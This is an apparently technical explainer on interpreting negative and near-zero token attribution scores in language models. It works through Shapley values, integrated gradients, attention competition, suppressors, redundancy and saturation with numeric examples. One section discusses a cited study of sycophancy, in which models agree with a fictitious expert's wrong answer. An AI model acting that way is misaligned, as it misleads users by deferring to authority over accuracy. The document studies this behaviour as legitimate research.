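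Some methods compute negative scores and then discard them. Grad-ELLM, by Huang and Chan, multiplies each token's attention weight and value by the gradient of the logit, then sets negative results to zero at each layer before combining the layers. Suppose a token contributes +2 at one layer and −5 at another. The sum is −3, but Grad-ELLM adds 2 and 0, so a token that counted against the output appears to support it.

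NormXLogit multiplies the length of a token's embedding by a logit, which it gets by applying the model's output layer to that token's final representation. The length is never negative, so the score takes its sign from the logit. Adding a constant to every logit can therefore change the sign of a score without changing any probability. For example, if the embedding has length 2 and the logit is −0.5, the score is −1, but adding 1 to every logit makes it +1. For models that predict a number instead of a label, the method uses an absolute distance instead of a logit, so the scores are never negative.

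### The methods side by side

Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that authors should report those assumptions with the scores. The table describes each method in its usual form, since combining a token's entries in another way can remove the sign:

| Method | Signed? | Do the scores add up? | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Yes | No | What changes if only this token goes? |
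| Shapley values | Yes | Yes, to the difference from the reference | What does this token change on average, over all orders of adding tokens? |
| LIME, ContextCite | Yes | Only roughly | What weight for this token best predicts the results of random removals? |
| AT2 | Yes, but without a unit | No | What does attention to this token predict about removing it? |
| Gradient norm | No | No | How fast could the target score change if this embedding moved slightly? |
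| Gradient × input | Yes | Only if the model is linear with no constant term | What changes if this embedding grows slightly in proportion? |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes in theory, roughly in practice | What is this token's average slope on the way from the reference, times the distance? |
| AttnLRP, CP-LRP | Yes | To the target score itself, less what biases and softmax keep | What share of the target score do the layer rules pass back to this token? |
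| ALTI-Logit | Yes | Only with the feed-forward blocks and biases included | How much logit did information from this token add or subtract through attention? |
| DeltaTrace | Yes | Yes, to the measured difference | What share of the effect of masking all the tokens together falls to this one? |
| Attention weights, rollout | No | To 1, whatever the output | How did the model distribute its attention? |
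| Grad-ELLM | No, negative parts become zero | No | At which tokens did attention raise the logit in at least some layers? |
| NormXLogit | For labels, but not for predicted numbers | No | What would the output layer predict from this token's final representation? |

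## What a negative score can mean

A negative score from any of the signed methods means that, by that method's accounting, the token lowered the target score. It doesn't show how. There are at least five possible causes, and more than one can apply to the same token:

| Cause | Example | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| The token supports a rival output | "Walton" when the answer is "Shakespeare" | One related rival gains most of the lost probability |
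| It reverses or weakens another token | "not" in "not good" | Most of the effect disappears when the other token is missing |
| It draws attention away from evidence | A comma beside the deciding word | Another filler that draws as much attention has the same effect |
| It corrects for irrelevant variation in another input | A patient's age beside a blood pressure reading | Across many cases, the input is unrelated to the true answer |
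| It reflects the reference or sampling noise | A neutral word scored against a biased filler | The sign changes with the reference or the random draws |

### Support for a rival output

Liang and colleagues use a passage that mentions the playwright William Shakespeare and the composer William Walton, and ask who wrote the play. Both names are candidate answers, so "Walton" can make the model less likely to answer "Shakespeare" without being evidence against that answer.

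A token can score negative on an output's log-probability because it raises the logit of a rival output more. Nguyen points out that the gradient of an output's log-probability is the gradient of its logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the logits' gradients. Suppose the model gives "Shakespeare" 60%, "Walton" 30% and everything else 10%, and that gradient × input for "Walton" in the prompt is +0.5 on the logit of "Shakespeare", +3 on the logit of "Walton" and 0 on the rest. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.2. "Walton" in the prompt then scores 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7 on the log-probability of "Shakespeare", even though it scores +0.5 on the logit, and 3 − 1.2 = +1.8 on the log-probability of "Walton".

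Probabilities sum to 1, so whenever a token makes one output less likely, others must become more likely. A gain in some other output therefore isn't enough to show that the negative score comes from support for a rival. The gain must also go mainly to one or a few outputs related to the token, as it does here.

### Reversing or weakening another token

Adding "not" lowers the target score by 3.5 when "good" is present and by only 0.5 when it is missing. A word like "awful" would presumably lower the score with or without "good". To tell the two cases apart, you need the target score with both words, with each word alone, and with neither.

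The token whose meaning is reversed can also score negative, as "good" does under leave-one-out. A word that only weakens another, as "bit" does to "disappointing", behaves like a word that reverses it.

A model could handle "not" in two ways. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, use prompts like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The model might *suppress* answers that fit "amphibian", such as "frog". Or it might combine "not" and "amphibian" into a new internal representation that *promotes* other answers, such as "mammal". Here are invented logits for each case, with "stone" as an unrelated word:

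| Prompt | "frog" | "mammal" | "stone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without "not" | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| With "not", which promotes "mammal" | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| With "not", which suppresses "frog" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A negative leave-one-out score for "not" can mean that "not" promotes "mammal" or that it suppresses "frog". The score on the log-probability of "frog" is negative in both cases, at −1.25 with promotion and −1.49 with suppression. The score on the logit of "frog" minus the logit of "mammal" is −4 in both cases. A logit difference distinguishes the two cases only when the foil is a word whose logit "not" doesn't change in either case. With "stone" as the foil, the score is 0 with promotion and −4 with suppression.

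Zhou and colleagues looked for both mechanisms in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They applied the output layer directly to the middle layers' attention outputs to see which vocabulary tokens they raised or lowered most. A separate language model then judged whether those tokens were related to the negated phrase. In more than 80% of the examples, attention promoted words that fit "not Y", such as "solid" for "not gas". In more than 30%, it suppressed words related to Y itself, such as "Europeans" when Y was "Europe". An example counted if even one matching word appeared in any of the layers, so these figures show how often each mechanism appeared but give little information about its strength.

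If promotion is the main mechanism, "not" has a negative score on "frog" mostly because "mammal" and other rivals gain. This would also be a case of the previous cause, but one that depends on a second word.

A model can get a negation wrong even when "not" has a negative score. Six open-weight models preferred the correct answer on only 45% to 58% of negated prompts, compared with more than 91% of the same prompts without the negation. But adding the negation moved the logit difference towards the correct answer in at least 95% of the pairs. The prompts in each pair differ only in the negation, so this shift is in effect the leave-one-out score of "not". Therefore, even when a model wrongly answers "frog", "not" will usually have a negative score on "frog" minus "mammal", but the effect is too small to change the answer.

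The researchers traced many of these errors to attention in later layers, which promoted the answer that ignores the negation. When they restricted that attention to the first token and the current one, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to up to 67.8% for Llama-3.1 and from 45.2% to up to 65.9% for Mistral. All their prompts contain an explicit negation, so the results may not apply to words like "unhappy" or "seldom".

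### Competition for attention

A token can also score negative just by being there. Suppose one attention head produces the target score. The prompt has one piece of evidence, with a value of 4, and one filler token, with a value of 0. The head gives them equal attention:

| Tokens present | Target score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Evidence | 4 |
| Filler | 0 |
| Both | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 |

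The filler's leave-one-out score is 2 − 4 = −2. Its Shapley value is −1, the average of its effect when added first (0) and when added second (−2), and the evidence's Shapley value is +3. The filler contains nothing that counts against the answer. Its scores are negative because it moves the target score towards zero. If the evidence had a value of −4 instead, adding the filler would raise the target score from −4 to −2, so the filler's leave-one-out score would be +2.

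More generally, suppose a token has attention weight w and value u, and the weighted average value of the other tokens is m. If removing the token rescales the other weights to sum to 1, its leave-one-out score at this head is w × (u − m). *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and State, 2026) has a formula that gives the same result for removing any set of tokens. A token with a value of 1 in place of the filler would score 0.5 × (1 − 4) = −1.5, although on its own it would raise the target score from 0 to 1. Weak evidence for an answer can therefore score negative when it appears alongside strong evidence for the same answer.

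The score depends on how the token is removed. Deleting the filler gives −2, but replacing it with a padding token that attracts just as much attention gives 0. Setting its attention weight to zero without rescaling the others also gives 0, because the evidence keeps its weight of 0.5. CP-LRP, the relevance method that treats attention weights as constants, also gives the filler a score of 0, because the filler's value is zero. DeltaTrace's softmax rule, however, carries the competition between tokens back to the input, so it can give a filler a negative score.

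Mudarisov and colleagues show that real models face this kind of competition. They kept one supporting fact in the prompt, added up to 4,000 tokens of background text, and measured how well four models answered 100 questions about the fact. All four models had a higher average loss on the correct answer with 4,000 tokens of background than with none. The fact's tokens also received less attention and ranked lower by attention. An individual background token became less likely to outrank a token of the fact, but more background tokens did so in total because there were so many more of them. The experiment doesn't isolate attention as the cause of the higher loss, because extra text can mislead a model in other ways too.

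*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find a document among many to the same effect. Softmax spreads attention more thinly as the number of documents grows, and one of the paper's remedies is to include fewer tokens in the softmax. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on logic questions. The model still answered well when they erased the internal values of nearly every token except the question mark at one layer. Accuracy fell gradually as they restored more of the other tokens but kept the full stops erased. They hypothesize that the restored tokens dilute the question mark.

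When many tokens together lower the target score, each may have only a tiny negative score. If the evidence alone gives a target score of 4, adding 99 fillers that get the same attention lowers it to 4/100 = 0.04. Deleting one filler raises it to 4/99, so each filler's leave-one-out score is about −0.0004, although together they lower the target score by 3.96.

### Correcting for irrelevant variation

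Some inputs help a model only by cancelling noise in another input. An input of this kind is a *suppressor variable*. It has no statistical relationship with the true answer, but a model that uses it predicts the answer better. (The suppression of "frog" by "not" is a different thing.)

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give an example with two features. The true answer is y, and x₂ is unrelated to it. The other feature mixes the two, x₁ = y − x₂. The best linear model is x₁ + x₂, which recovers y exactly. Suppose y is +1 or −1 and x₂ is +3 or −3, with all four combinations equally common. With a reference of zero, each feature's score equals its value:

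| True answer y | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| +1 | +4 | −3 | +1 |
| −1 | −4 | +3 | −1 |
| −1 | +2 | −3 | −1 |

x₂ has a score of −3 in two cases, one where the true answer is +1 and one where it is −1, so the sign of its score doesn't indicate the true answer. The −3 only cancels the surplus of 3 in x₁.

Haufe and colleagues also describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because blood pressure normally rises with age, a good model compares each reading with what is normal at the patient's age. Suppose the normal value is 100 plus half the age, and the model outputs the excess over that value. For a prompt about an 80-year-old with a reading of 150, the excess is 150 − 140 = 10. Replacing 80 with a reference age of 40 would make the excess 150 − 120 = 30, so "80" scores 10 − 30 = −20. Age and the disease are unrelated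 in this example, but a reader could easily take the negative score to mean that older people are less likely to have the disease.

The score comes from changing the age while the blood pressure stays at 150. In the real population, an older patient would also tend to have higher blood pressure, and the two changes would cancel. In the two-feature example the cancellation is exact, so the output doesn't depend on x₂ when x₁ changes with it.

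Choosing another attribution method usually doesn't solve the problem. Haufe and colleagues list gradients, integrated gradients, relevance propagation, LIME and Shapley values among the methods that give non-zero scores to suppressors. These scores can be large. In a version of the example where the two features have correlated noise, let c be the correlation, and let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations of the noise in the informative and uninformative features. The best model's weight on the uninformative feature is then −c × s₁/s₂ times its weight on the informative one. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is −1.01, so the uninformative feature's weight is slightly larger in magnitude.

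You need many cases to recognise a suppressor. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) shows that one approach, which measures the covariance between each feature and the model's output across the data, gives suppressors a score of exactly zero in the paper's example. In the table above, the covariance with the output is 0 for x₂ and 1 for x₁.

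In an audit of demographic details, a negative score for a person's age or gender may mean that the model treats it as evidence against the output, or that the model uses it as a suppressor, to remove its influence from another input. A single attribution score can't distinguish the two. According to *Feature salience* (2026), attribution scores alone also can't separate a suppressor from a *shortcut*, a feature that a model wrongly relies on because it happened to predict the answer in training. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that measuring importance requires knowing the causal relationships between the inputs.

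These examples use simple models with two numerical inputs. They prove that such scores can occur, but don't show how often they occur among the tokens of a prompt.

### The reference and sampling noise

A negative score can also be a measurement error caused by a biased filler or too few random draws. Recomputing the scores with a different filler or new draws reveals both problems.

Integrated gradients has another source of error on language models. Besides the large, distorted slopes near the zero end of the path, *Jacobian Scopes* found that function words such as "and" often had the largest slopes further along, although they had no bearing on the prediction. The paper measured only the size of these slopes, but the signed version of the method also includes their signs when it adds them up.

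Suppose the slope for a comma is −4 over the first tenth of the path and +0.2 over the rest. Its score is −0.4 + 0.18 = −0.22. The negative part comes entirely from inputs that are close to all zeros. Near the real prompt, the comma slightly raises the target score.

Other negative scores are accurate but only describe the comparison, like the −4 that "acceptable" gets against "excellent".

### Punctuation in the sycophancy study

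The largest published count of negative token scores comes from a study of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user or an authority who is wrong. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a fictitious expert's credentials and the expert's claim that a wrong option was correct. Each prompt ended with "My answer is".

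The study used 855 prompts, one for each of the three wrong options on 285 questions. Five models with 8 billion parameters (four from the Llama 3 family and Qwen3-8B) answered each prompt in six arrangements of the text, giving 25,650 responses. For each response, the study applied integrated gradients to the logit of the option the model chose.

About half of the 2.44 million token scores were negative, both in the questions and in the text about the expert. The largest negative scores were overwhelmingly on full stops, commas, colons, formatting tokens and function words such as "the" and "of". No model's 25 most negative tokens included words like "Harvard" or "Professor", or terms from the questions. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that negative scores mark tokens that "resist the prediction", and their main measure counts only positive scores.

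One problem with this conclusion is that the scores are computed for the chosen option's logit alone. A comma that lowers the logits of all four options equally gets a negative score without affecting the choice, and the study doesn't report scores for the difference between the chosen option's logit and the others.

Competition for attention could produce the same pattern. Attention sinks are often the first token, delimiters or punctuation (*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, 2026). If a comma takes attention away from the evidence, it can lower the logit of the chosen option without favouring another option.

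The reference could also be a cause, but the study doesn't state which one it used. If it was a zero embedding, the large scores of function words could come from the unnatural part of the path that *Jacobian Scopes* describes. The even split between positive and negative scores is also consistent with noise, because a token with no real effect is about equally likely to get either sign.

One of the study's examples supports this explanation. In a response by Qwen3-8B, the second-highest score in the prompt, +33.6, went to a full stop followed by line breaks. A comma, a space and the word "is" were also in the top ten. If the same kinds of tokens have some of the largest scores in both directions, they probably don't consistently oppose the prediction. They are also among the most common tokens in English text, so they have more chances to produce extreme scores. *Aligning What LLMs Do and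 Say* excludes punctuation and formatting markers from its scores to reduce noise.

These tokens can still be useful to the model. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) deleted them from questions in MMLU, the benchmark that the sycophancy study also used. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 41.9% without punctuation, 36.5% without common function words and 35.1% without either. The other three models they tested also did worse, so on average these tokens helped the models choose the right option. The experiment doesn't show what a single negative score means, because it deleted whole classes of tokens at once and measured accuracy rather than the logit of the chosen option.

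The role of punctuation also varies between models. Chauhan and colleagues found that full stops and question marks were both necessary and sufficient for correct answers in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of a DeepSeek model's 24 layers and none of a Gemma model's layers.

Nguyen and colleagues did not test the effect of removing tokens with negative scores. They did replace the five highest-scoring tokens with padding in each of a sample of prompts, but only to develop a method for making the models less sycophantic. One could test the negative tokens by deleting them and recording the logits of all four options. If these tokens count against the chosen option, deleting them should raise its logit relative to the other three.

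## What a near-zero score can mean

In one study of clinical trials, researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule on who could take part had no effect on patients' survival. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite this as an example of a common mistake, since a zero score doesn't in general show that the output is insensitive to an input. A token with no effect does get a zero from most signed methods, but so can a token with a large one. Here are three cases with two tokens, A and B:

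| Case | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Leave-one-out score of A | Shapley value of A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B are redundant | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A and B cancel | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −4 |

The interaction is A's effect when B is present minus A's effect when B is absent. A is irrelevant only in the first row, where adding it changes nothing in either context. That zero applies only to the chosen target score, so "speaks" can have no effect on "French" minus "Italian" but may still affect other targets.

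### Redundancy

Suppose the target score for "French" after the prompt "Anna lives in Paris, the capital of France, and speaks" is 1 if the prompt contains "Paris", "France" or both, and 0 if it contains neither. Deleting either word alone changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out score of 0, but deleting both lowers the target score by 1. Each word's Shapley value is 0.5. If any one of k words is enough, each has a Shapley value of 1/k, so 50 mentions of France would score 0.02 each.

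Long documents repeat themselves often enough for this to matter. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, found that about one in five questions in a benchmark of long documents relied on a fact that the document also stated outside the annotated location. They then gave four models six pages containing a fact and at least one copy of it, and covered up parts of the text:

- With only the annotated location covered, 76% to 94% of the previously correct answers stayed correct.
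- With every copy covered, 20% to 53% stayed correct.

For 41% to 56% of the correct answers, covering one location suggested that the answer didn't depend on the fact, but covering all of them showed that it did. Random masks of the same area changed only 4% to 10% of answers. The samples were small (25 to 32 answers per model), but the gap was large for every model.

In the same experiment, ContextCite, which fits a linear formula to random removals, spread the credit over the copies. The annotated location got about a third of the score that such a location gets when the fact appears only once, and the scores of all the copies added up to about the full amount.

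Removing all the copies together is therefore the test for redundancy. It shows whether the answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model used.

The other copy may be in the model's memory. Suppose a passage gives a year, and the model assigns that year a probability of 95% with the passage and 93% without it. The passage's leave-one-out score is ln(0.95 / 0.93) = 0.02 nats. Now suppose that editing the passage to give a different year lowers the original year's probability to 2%, a drop of 3.9 nats. The model was following the passage, but it would probably have given the same year without it.

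Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, made this kind of edit at scale. They replaced a value in the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. Qwen2.5-7B could also produce the original value without the passages for 220 claims, and it switched to the false value in 191 of them.

Leave-one-out scores were poor at distinguishing these claims from those where the model stuck to its memory. Given one claim of each kind, the scores ranked the two correctly 54% to 67% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. ContextCite reached 51% on Qwen2.5-7B. Changing what a passage says is a better way to find out whether a model follows it than deleting the passage.

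Some methods give redundant text a score of zero by design. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) score each part of a prompt by the information it adds about the output beyond what the rest of the prompt provides. In their example, a person asks for directions to a café. One passer-by says to turn left, a second repeats the advice, and a third says to turn right. They argue that the credit for turning left should go mainly to the first passer-by. But they prove that two exact duplicates both score zero, because neither adds information beyond the other. If the first two passers-by used identical words, all three pieces of advice would score about zero.

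### Cancellation

Suppose a prompt contains the instruction "Reverse the list" twice, and the model carries out both. The target score is the logit of the list's last item minus the logit of its middle item, both measured at the first word of the answer. Either instruction alone raises this score from 0 to 2, and adding the other returns it to 0. Each instruction's Shapley value is the average of +2 (when added first) and −2 (when added second), which is 0. The two values sum to 0, which matches the difference in target score between the full prompt and the reference.

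A linear fit to the four runs also gives both instructions a weight of 0. It predicts 1 for every run and is off by 1 each time, so a poor fit is a warning sign. Leave-one-out detects this case because deleting either instruction alone raises the target score by 2.

Effects can also cancel within a single token, when it raises the target score through one part of the network and lowers it through another. *AtP* (2024), a study of slope-based estimates for a model's internal parts, found this kind of cancellation in important parts that the estimates missed. In one case the direct effect on the output was 12.2 times the total effect, so the indirect effects must have cancelled most of it. A near-zero total can therefore be correct even when the token has two large, opposing effects.

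### Interaction scores

Measuring the interaction between two tokens separates the three cases in the table and takes four runs. Measuring it for all pairs among 100 tokens takes 5,051 runs, and larger groups can interact too. With only a few units, you can run every combination. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tests all 2⁵ = 32 combinations of five components of a language model agent's instructions.

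Longer prompts require a search for interactions, which *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) scales to about 1,000 inputs by assuming that only a few interactions matter. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" a positive score each, while SPEX reports the pair as a unit. In another example, GPT-4o mini gives the wrong answer to a changed version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people. SPEX finds a negative interaction between "pulling", "lever" and the two mentions of "trolley", which suggests that the model was answering the familiar version.

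SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) needs about a tenth as many. It fits decision trees to the model's outputs on randomly masked prompts and reads the interactions off the trees. This works because when a group of words has a large interaction, smaller groups of those words usually interact too. In the paper's tests, when a group had one of the largest interactions, so did more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one word from it.

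A pure cancellation is an exception to this pattern, because the pair matters but neither word does on average. A tree that picks one word at a time gains nothing by starting with either. The 80% figure suggests that such pairs are uncommon among the largest interactions, at least in the sentiment and image-captioning tasks that Butler and colleagues checked.

To reduce computation, *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) suggests using coarser units than tokens, or computing interactions for only a few salient inputs. If you pick those inputs by their Shapley values, you will leave out the ones whose positive and negative effects cancel. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) found that interactions shared by two language models tend to involve fewer tokens than those found in only one, which is some reason to start with pairs of tokens.

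Sign conventions for interaction scores differ, so it helps to check which one a method uses before reading its scores. In the table above and in SPEX, a negative interaction between two words that support the same output means redundancy. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026), which compares search tools, uses a measure where positive means redundancy. The scale varies too. When there are only two words, the coefficients that SPEX and ProxySPEX compute are a quarter of the pair interactions defined here, so the −4 for the cancelling pair becomes −1.

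### Saturation

The slope at the real input can be zero because the token has already had its full effect. For the clipped function from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, min(x, 1) at x = 2, gradient × input gives 2 × 0 = 0. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the path from 0 to 2, which is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second. Multiplying that average of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in output.

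The table adds two related functions, with a reference of 0 for every input:

| Method | min(x, 1) at x = 2 | min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at x₁ = x₂ = 1, each input | min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The middle function is the "Paris" and "France" example in another form, so saturation and redundancy can be the same thing. For the last function, also from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, integrated gradients gives x₂ a score of 0, even though setting x₂ to 0 would make the output 0. This happens because x₂ is three times x₁ all along the path, so x₁ is always the smaller and the slope for x₂ is always 0. The paper calls the choice between this result and the Shapley value "somewhat subjective", but the leave-one-out score is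 better for finding out whether x₂ can be removed.

Attention saturates in the same way. If two tokens compete for attention with scores of 10 and 0 before softmax, the first gets 99.995% of the weight. Based on the slope there, lowering its score to 0 should reduce its weight by less than 0.05 percentage points, but the drop would be about 50. *AtP* found that many of the important parts its slope-based estimates missed had large changes in attention, and it attributes these misses to saturation.

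One remedy is to add a term for curvature, which measures how fast the slope changes. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) computes a diagnostic for each internal part of a model and corrects only the parts where the diagnostic exceeds 0.3. On Gemma-2-2B, it corrected 19% of the parts and the median error fell by 30%. On Pythia-410M, it corrected 7% of the parts and the median error fell by 10%.

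*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) combines curvature with the change in the model's output when a token is masked. At x = 2, the clipped function has zero slope and zero curvature, but masking would reveal the effect. HETA's scores are never negative, so they can show how strongly a token that a gradient method wrongly scored as zero affects the output, but not whether it raises or lowers it.

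The simplest check on a near-zero gradient × input score is to remove the token and run the model again. If the output doesn't change, the next check is to remove the token together with others that might have the same effect.

### Zeros that come from the method

Some scores are zero whatever the model does, such as those of tokens that DeltaTrace keeps the same in both runs. In the prompt "Anna moved from Rome to Paris and now speaks", if DeltaTrace changes only the three names, "speaks" scores 0, even though deleting it might lower the probability of "French" from 60% to 1%, a loss of 4.1 nats. A display should mark such tokens as not scored.

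Sparsity penalties also produce exact zeros, especially when evidence is redundant. Suppose a document contains six copies of a fact, and having at least one copy raises the log-odds of the response by 1. If each run keeps each sentence with 50% probability, a given copy makes a difference only when the other five are missing, which happens in 1 run out of 32. Its fitted weight would be about 0.03. ContextCite's penalty sets weights below about 0.04 to zero, so all six copies would score exactly 0. Refitting without the penalty, or treating the copies as one unit, would give nonzero scores.

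A reference that resembles the real token can also produce a near-zero score. If "French" has a probability of 60% with "Paris" in the prompt and 58% with "Lyon", then "Paris" scores 0.03 nats against "Lyon". If the probability is 3% with "Berlin", "Paris" scores 3.0 nats against "Berlin". The near-zero score means that the choice between the two French cities hardly affects the prediction, so it is worth trying a more distant reference before calling the token irrelevant.

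### How small is negligible?

A score often looks like zero only because another score is much larger. *Jacobian Scopes* shows a prompt where integrated gradients gave most of the weight to the earliest tokens, which obscured the decisive word, "Columbia". A chart with colors scaled to the largest score would show such a word as almost white.

Cut-offs based on shares have the same weakness. One rule in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* sets negative leave-one-out scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum. It counts a passage as support if its share is at least 1/k, where k is the number of passages. Suppose four passages score 3, 0.9, 0.1 and 0 nats. The second has a share of 22.5%, just under the 25% cut-off, so the rule treats its contribution as the model's own knowledge. Yet deleting that passage would cut the probability of the response to 41% of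 its original value. If the scores were 0.03, 0.01, 0 and 0, the first two would both count as support, although deleting either would lower the probability by at most 3%.

A cut-off in the units of the target score avoids this. For log-probabilities, a score below 0.1 nats means that the token changes the probability by less than about 10%, whatever the other tokens' scores are. But the cut-off applies to only one token at a time, so a hundred tokens with scores of 0.05 each all fall below it, even though together they account for 5 nats, a factor of about 150 in probability. It therefore helps to also report the sum of the scores below the cut-off.

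With sampled scores, the cut-off also has to be compared with the spread between repeated runs. Suppose ten runs give a token an average score of 0.02 nats, and the cut-off is 0.1. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.05, the average is accurate to about ±0.03 (two standard errors), and the score is safely below the cut-off. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the margin is ±0.32, and the true score could be +0.3 or −0.3, so the token's effect is unknown rather than negligible.

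Methods that don't use sampling need a different baseline, such as the effect of removing random text of the same length. Yuan and colleagues used random masks this way. They also found that ContextCite's rankings of text blocks were only moderately stable between 64 and 128 runs, so they reported only averages over many questions.

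## Testing whether a negative score is right

People usually read a negative score as a prediction that removing the token will raise the target score. For a leave-one-out score this is true by definition, provided they remove the token the same way the method did. Shapley values and integrated gradients divide a total among all the tokens, so for them the prediction can be wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such scores can be no better than guessing for predicting how a model behaves near its actual input.

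### What the sign predicts

The theorem covers methods that are both additive and *linear*. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, it gives each input the score that input would get if its own function were the whole model. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

Suppose a user wants to know whether raising one input slightly would raise or lower the output. The user looks at the scores and applies some rule, such as "a negative score means lower". Let *specificity* be the probability that the rule answers "raise" when that is true, and *sensitivity* the probability that it answers "lower" when that is true, each for the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem states that

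specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin gives a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5, and always answering "lower" gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Both methods ignore the scores, but their specificity and sensitivity add up to the limit of 1, so no rule that uses only the scores can guarantee a better result.

Two functions of one variable show why. Both go from 0 at x = 0 to −1 at x = 1, but one falls steadily while the other falls to −2 at the midpoint and then rises:

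| Function | x = 0 | x = 0.5 | x = 0.9 | x = 1 | Slope at x = 1 | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | 0 | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Fall and rise | 0 | −2 | −1.2 | −1 | +2 | −1 |

One function of x has a constant slope of −1. Another has a slope of −4 from x = 0 to 0.5 and +2 from 0.5 to 1, so its average slope is also −1. Any additive method must give x a score of −1 for both functions, because x is the only input and has to account for the whole difference in output from the reference, x = 0. But lowering x from 1 to 0.9 raises the first function by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.2. For both functions, the score correctly predicts only that setting x to 0 raises the output by 1.

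The general proof uses the same idea, keeping the function fixed near the actual input and changing it further away, where the reference is. Suppose the function that falls and rises keeps its values between x = 0.9 and x = 1 but starts from −2 at x = 0. Its score becomes −1 − (−2) = +1, although nothing has changed near the input. By choosing the starting value, you can produce any score.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary within an interval around its actual value and that some reference values lie outside this interval. It also assumes that, for any behaviour near the input, the class of models includes functions that behave that way there but differently elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but the scores do identify the behaviour of purely linear models, which don't meet it.

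The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't imply that a particular trained model's signs are wrong half the time. But wrong signs can also be common on average. Bilodeau and colleagues consider simple models such as ax² − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. Suppose the reference values average 0 and their squares average 0.6. The score is then 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30% of the time. For models of this kind in general, the signs disagree between 25% and 50% of the time.

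They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets (five tabular, three image and none text) and used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not on the images.

### From numbers to tokens

A token can't change by a small amount, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to a prompt. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, the proof extends to discrete inputs that can take more than a few values. A short calculation shows the same problem for Shapley values. With two tokens, the Shapley value of A is the average of its effect on its own and its effect when B is present. A value of +0.5 is therefore compatible with any effect in the full prompt:

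| Effect of A alone | Effect of A when B is present | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | −1 | +0.5 |
| 0 | +1 | +0.5 |
| −2 | +3 | +0.5 |

The top row shows "good" in the review "not good". Longer prompts leave even more room for this because the full prompt counts for less in the average.

How often this matters in language models is an open question, but their internal features offer some evidence. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 such features with SHAP, integrated gradients and other methods, then steered the model along each feature at the last token and measured the effect. In the experiment with a linear classifier, the size of the scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects, but the correlation for direction was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The classifier's own weights did predict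 direction, with a correlation of 0.41. Part of this gap may arise because steering measures sensitivity from a feature's current value, while SHAP measures the contribution of that value relative to a reference.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. Suppose the output can't change by more than L per unit change in input. If you try n random values of one input within a range of width δ, the probability of detecting an effect of at least ε is 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ, with no false alarms. For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, and their example with ten inputs takes about 20,000. Testing the effect of deleting one token takes only one extra run.

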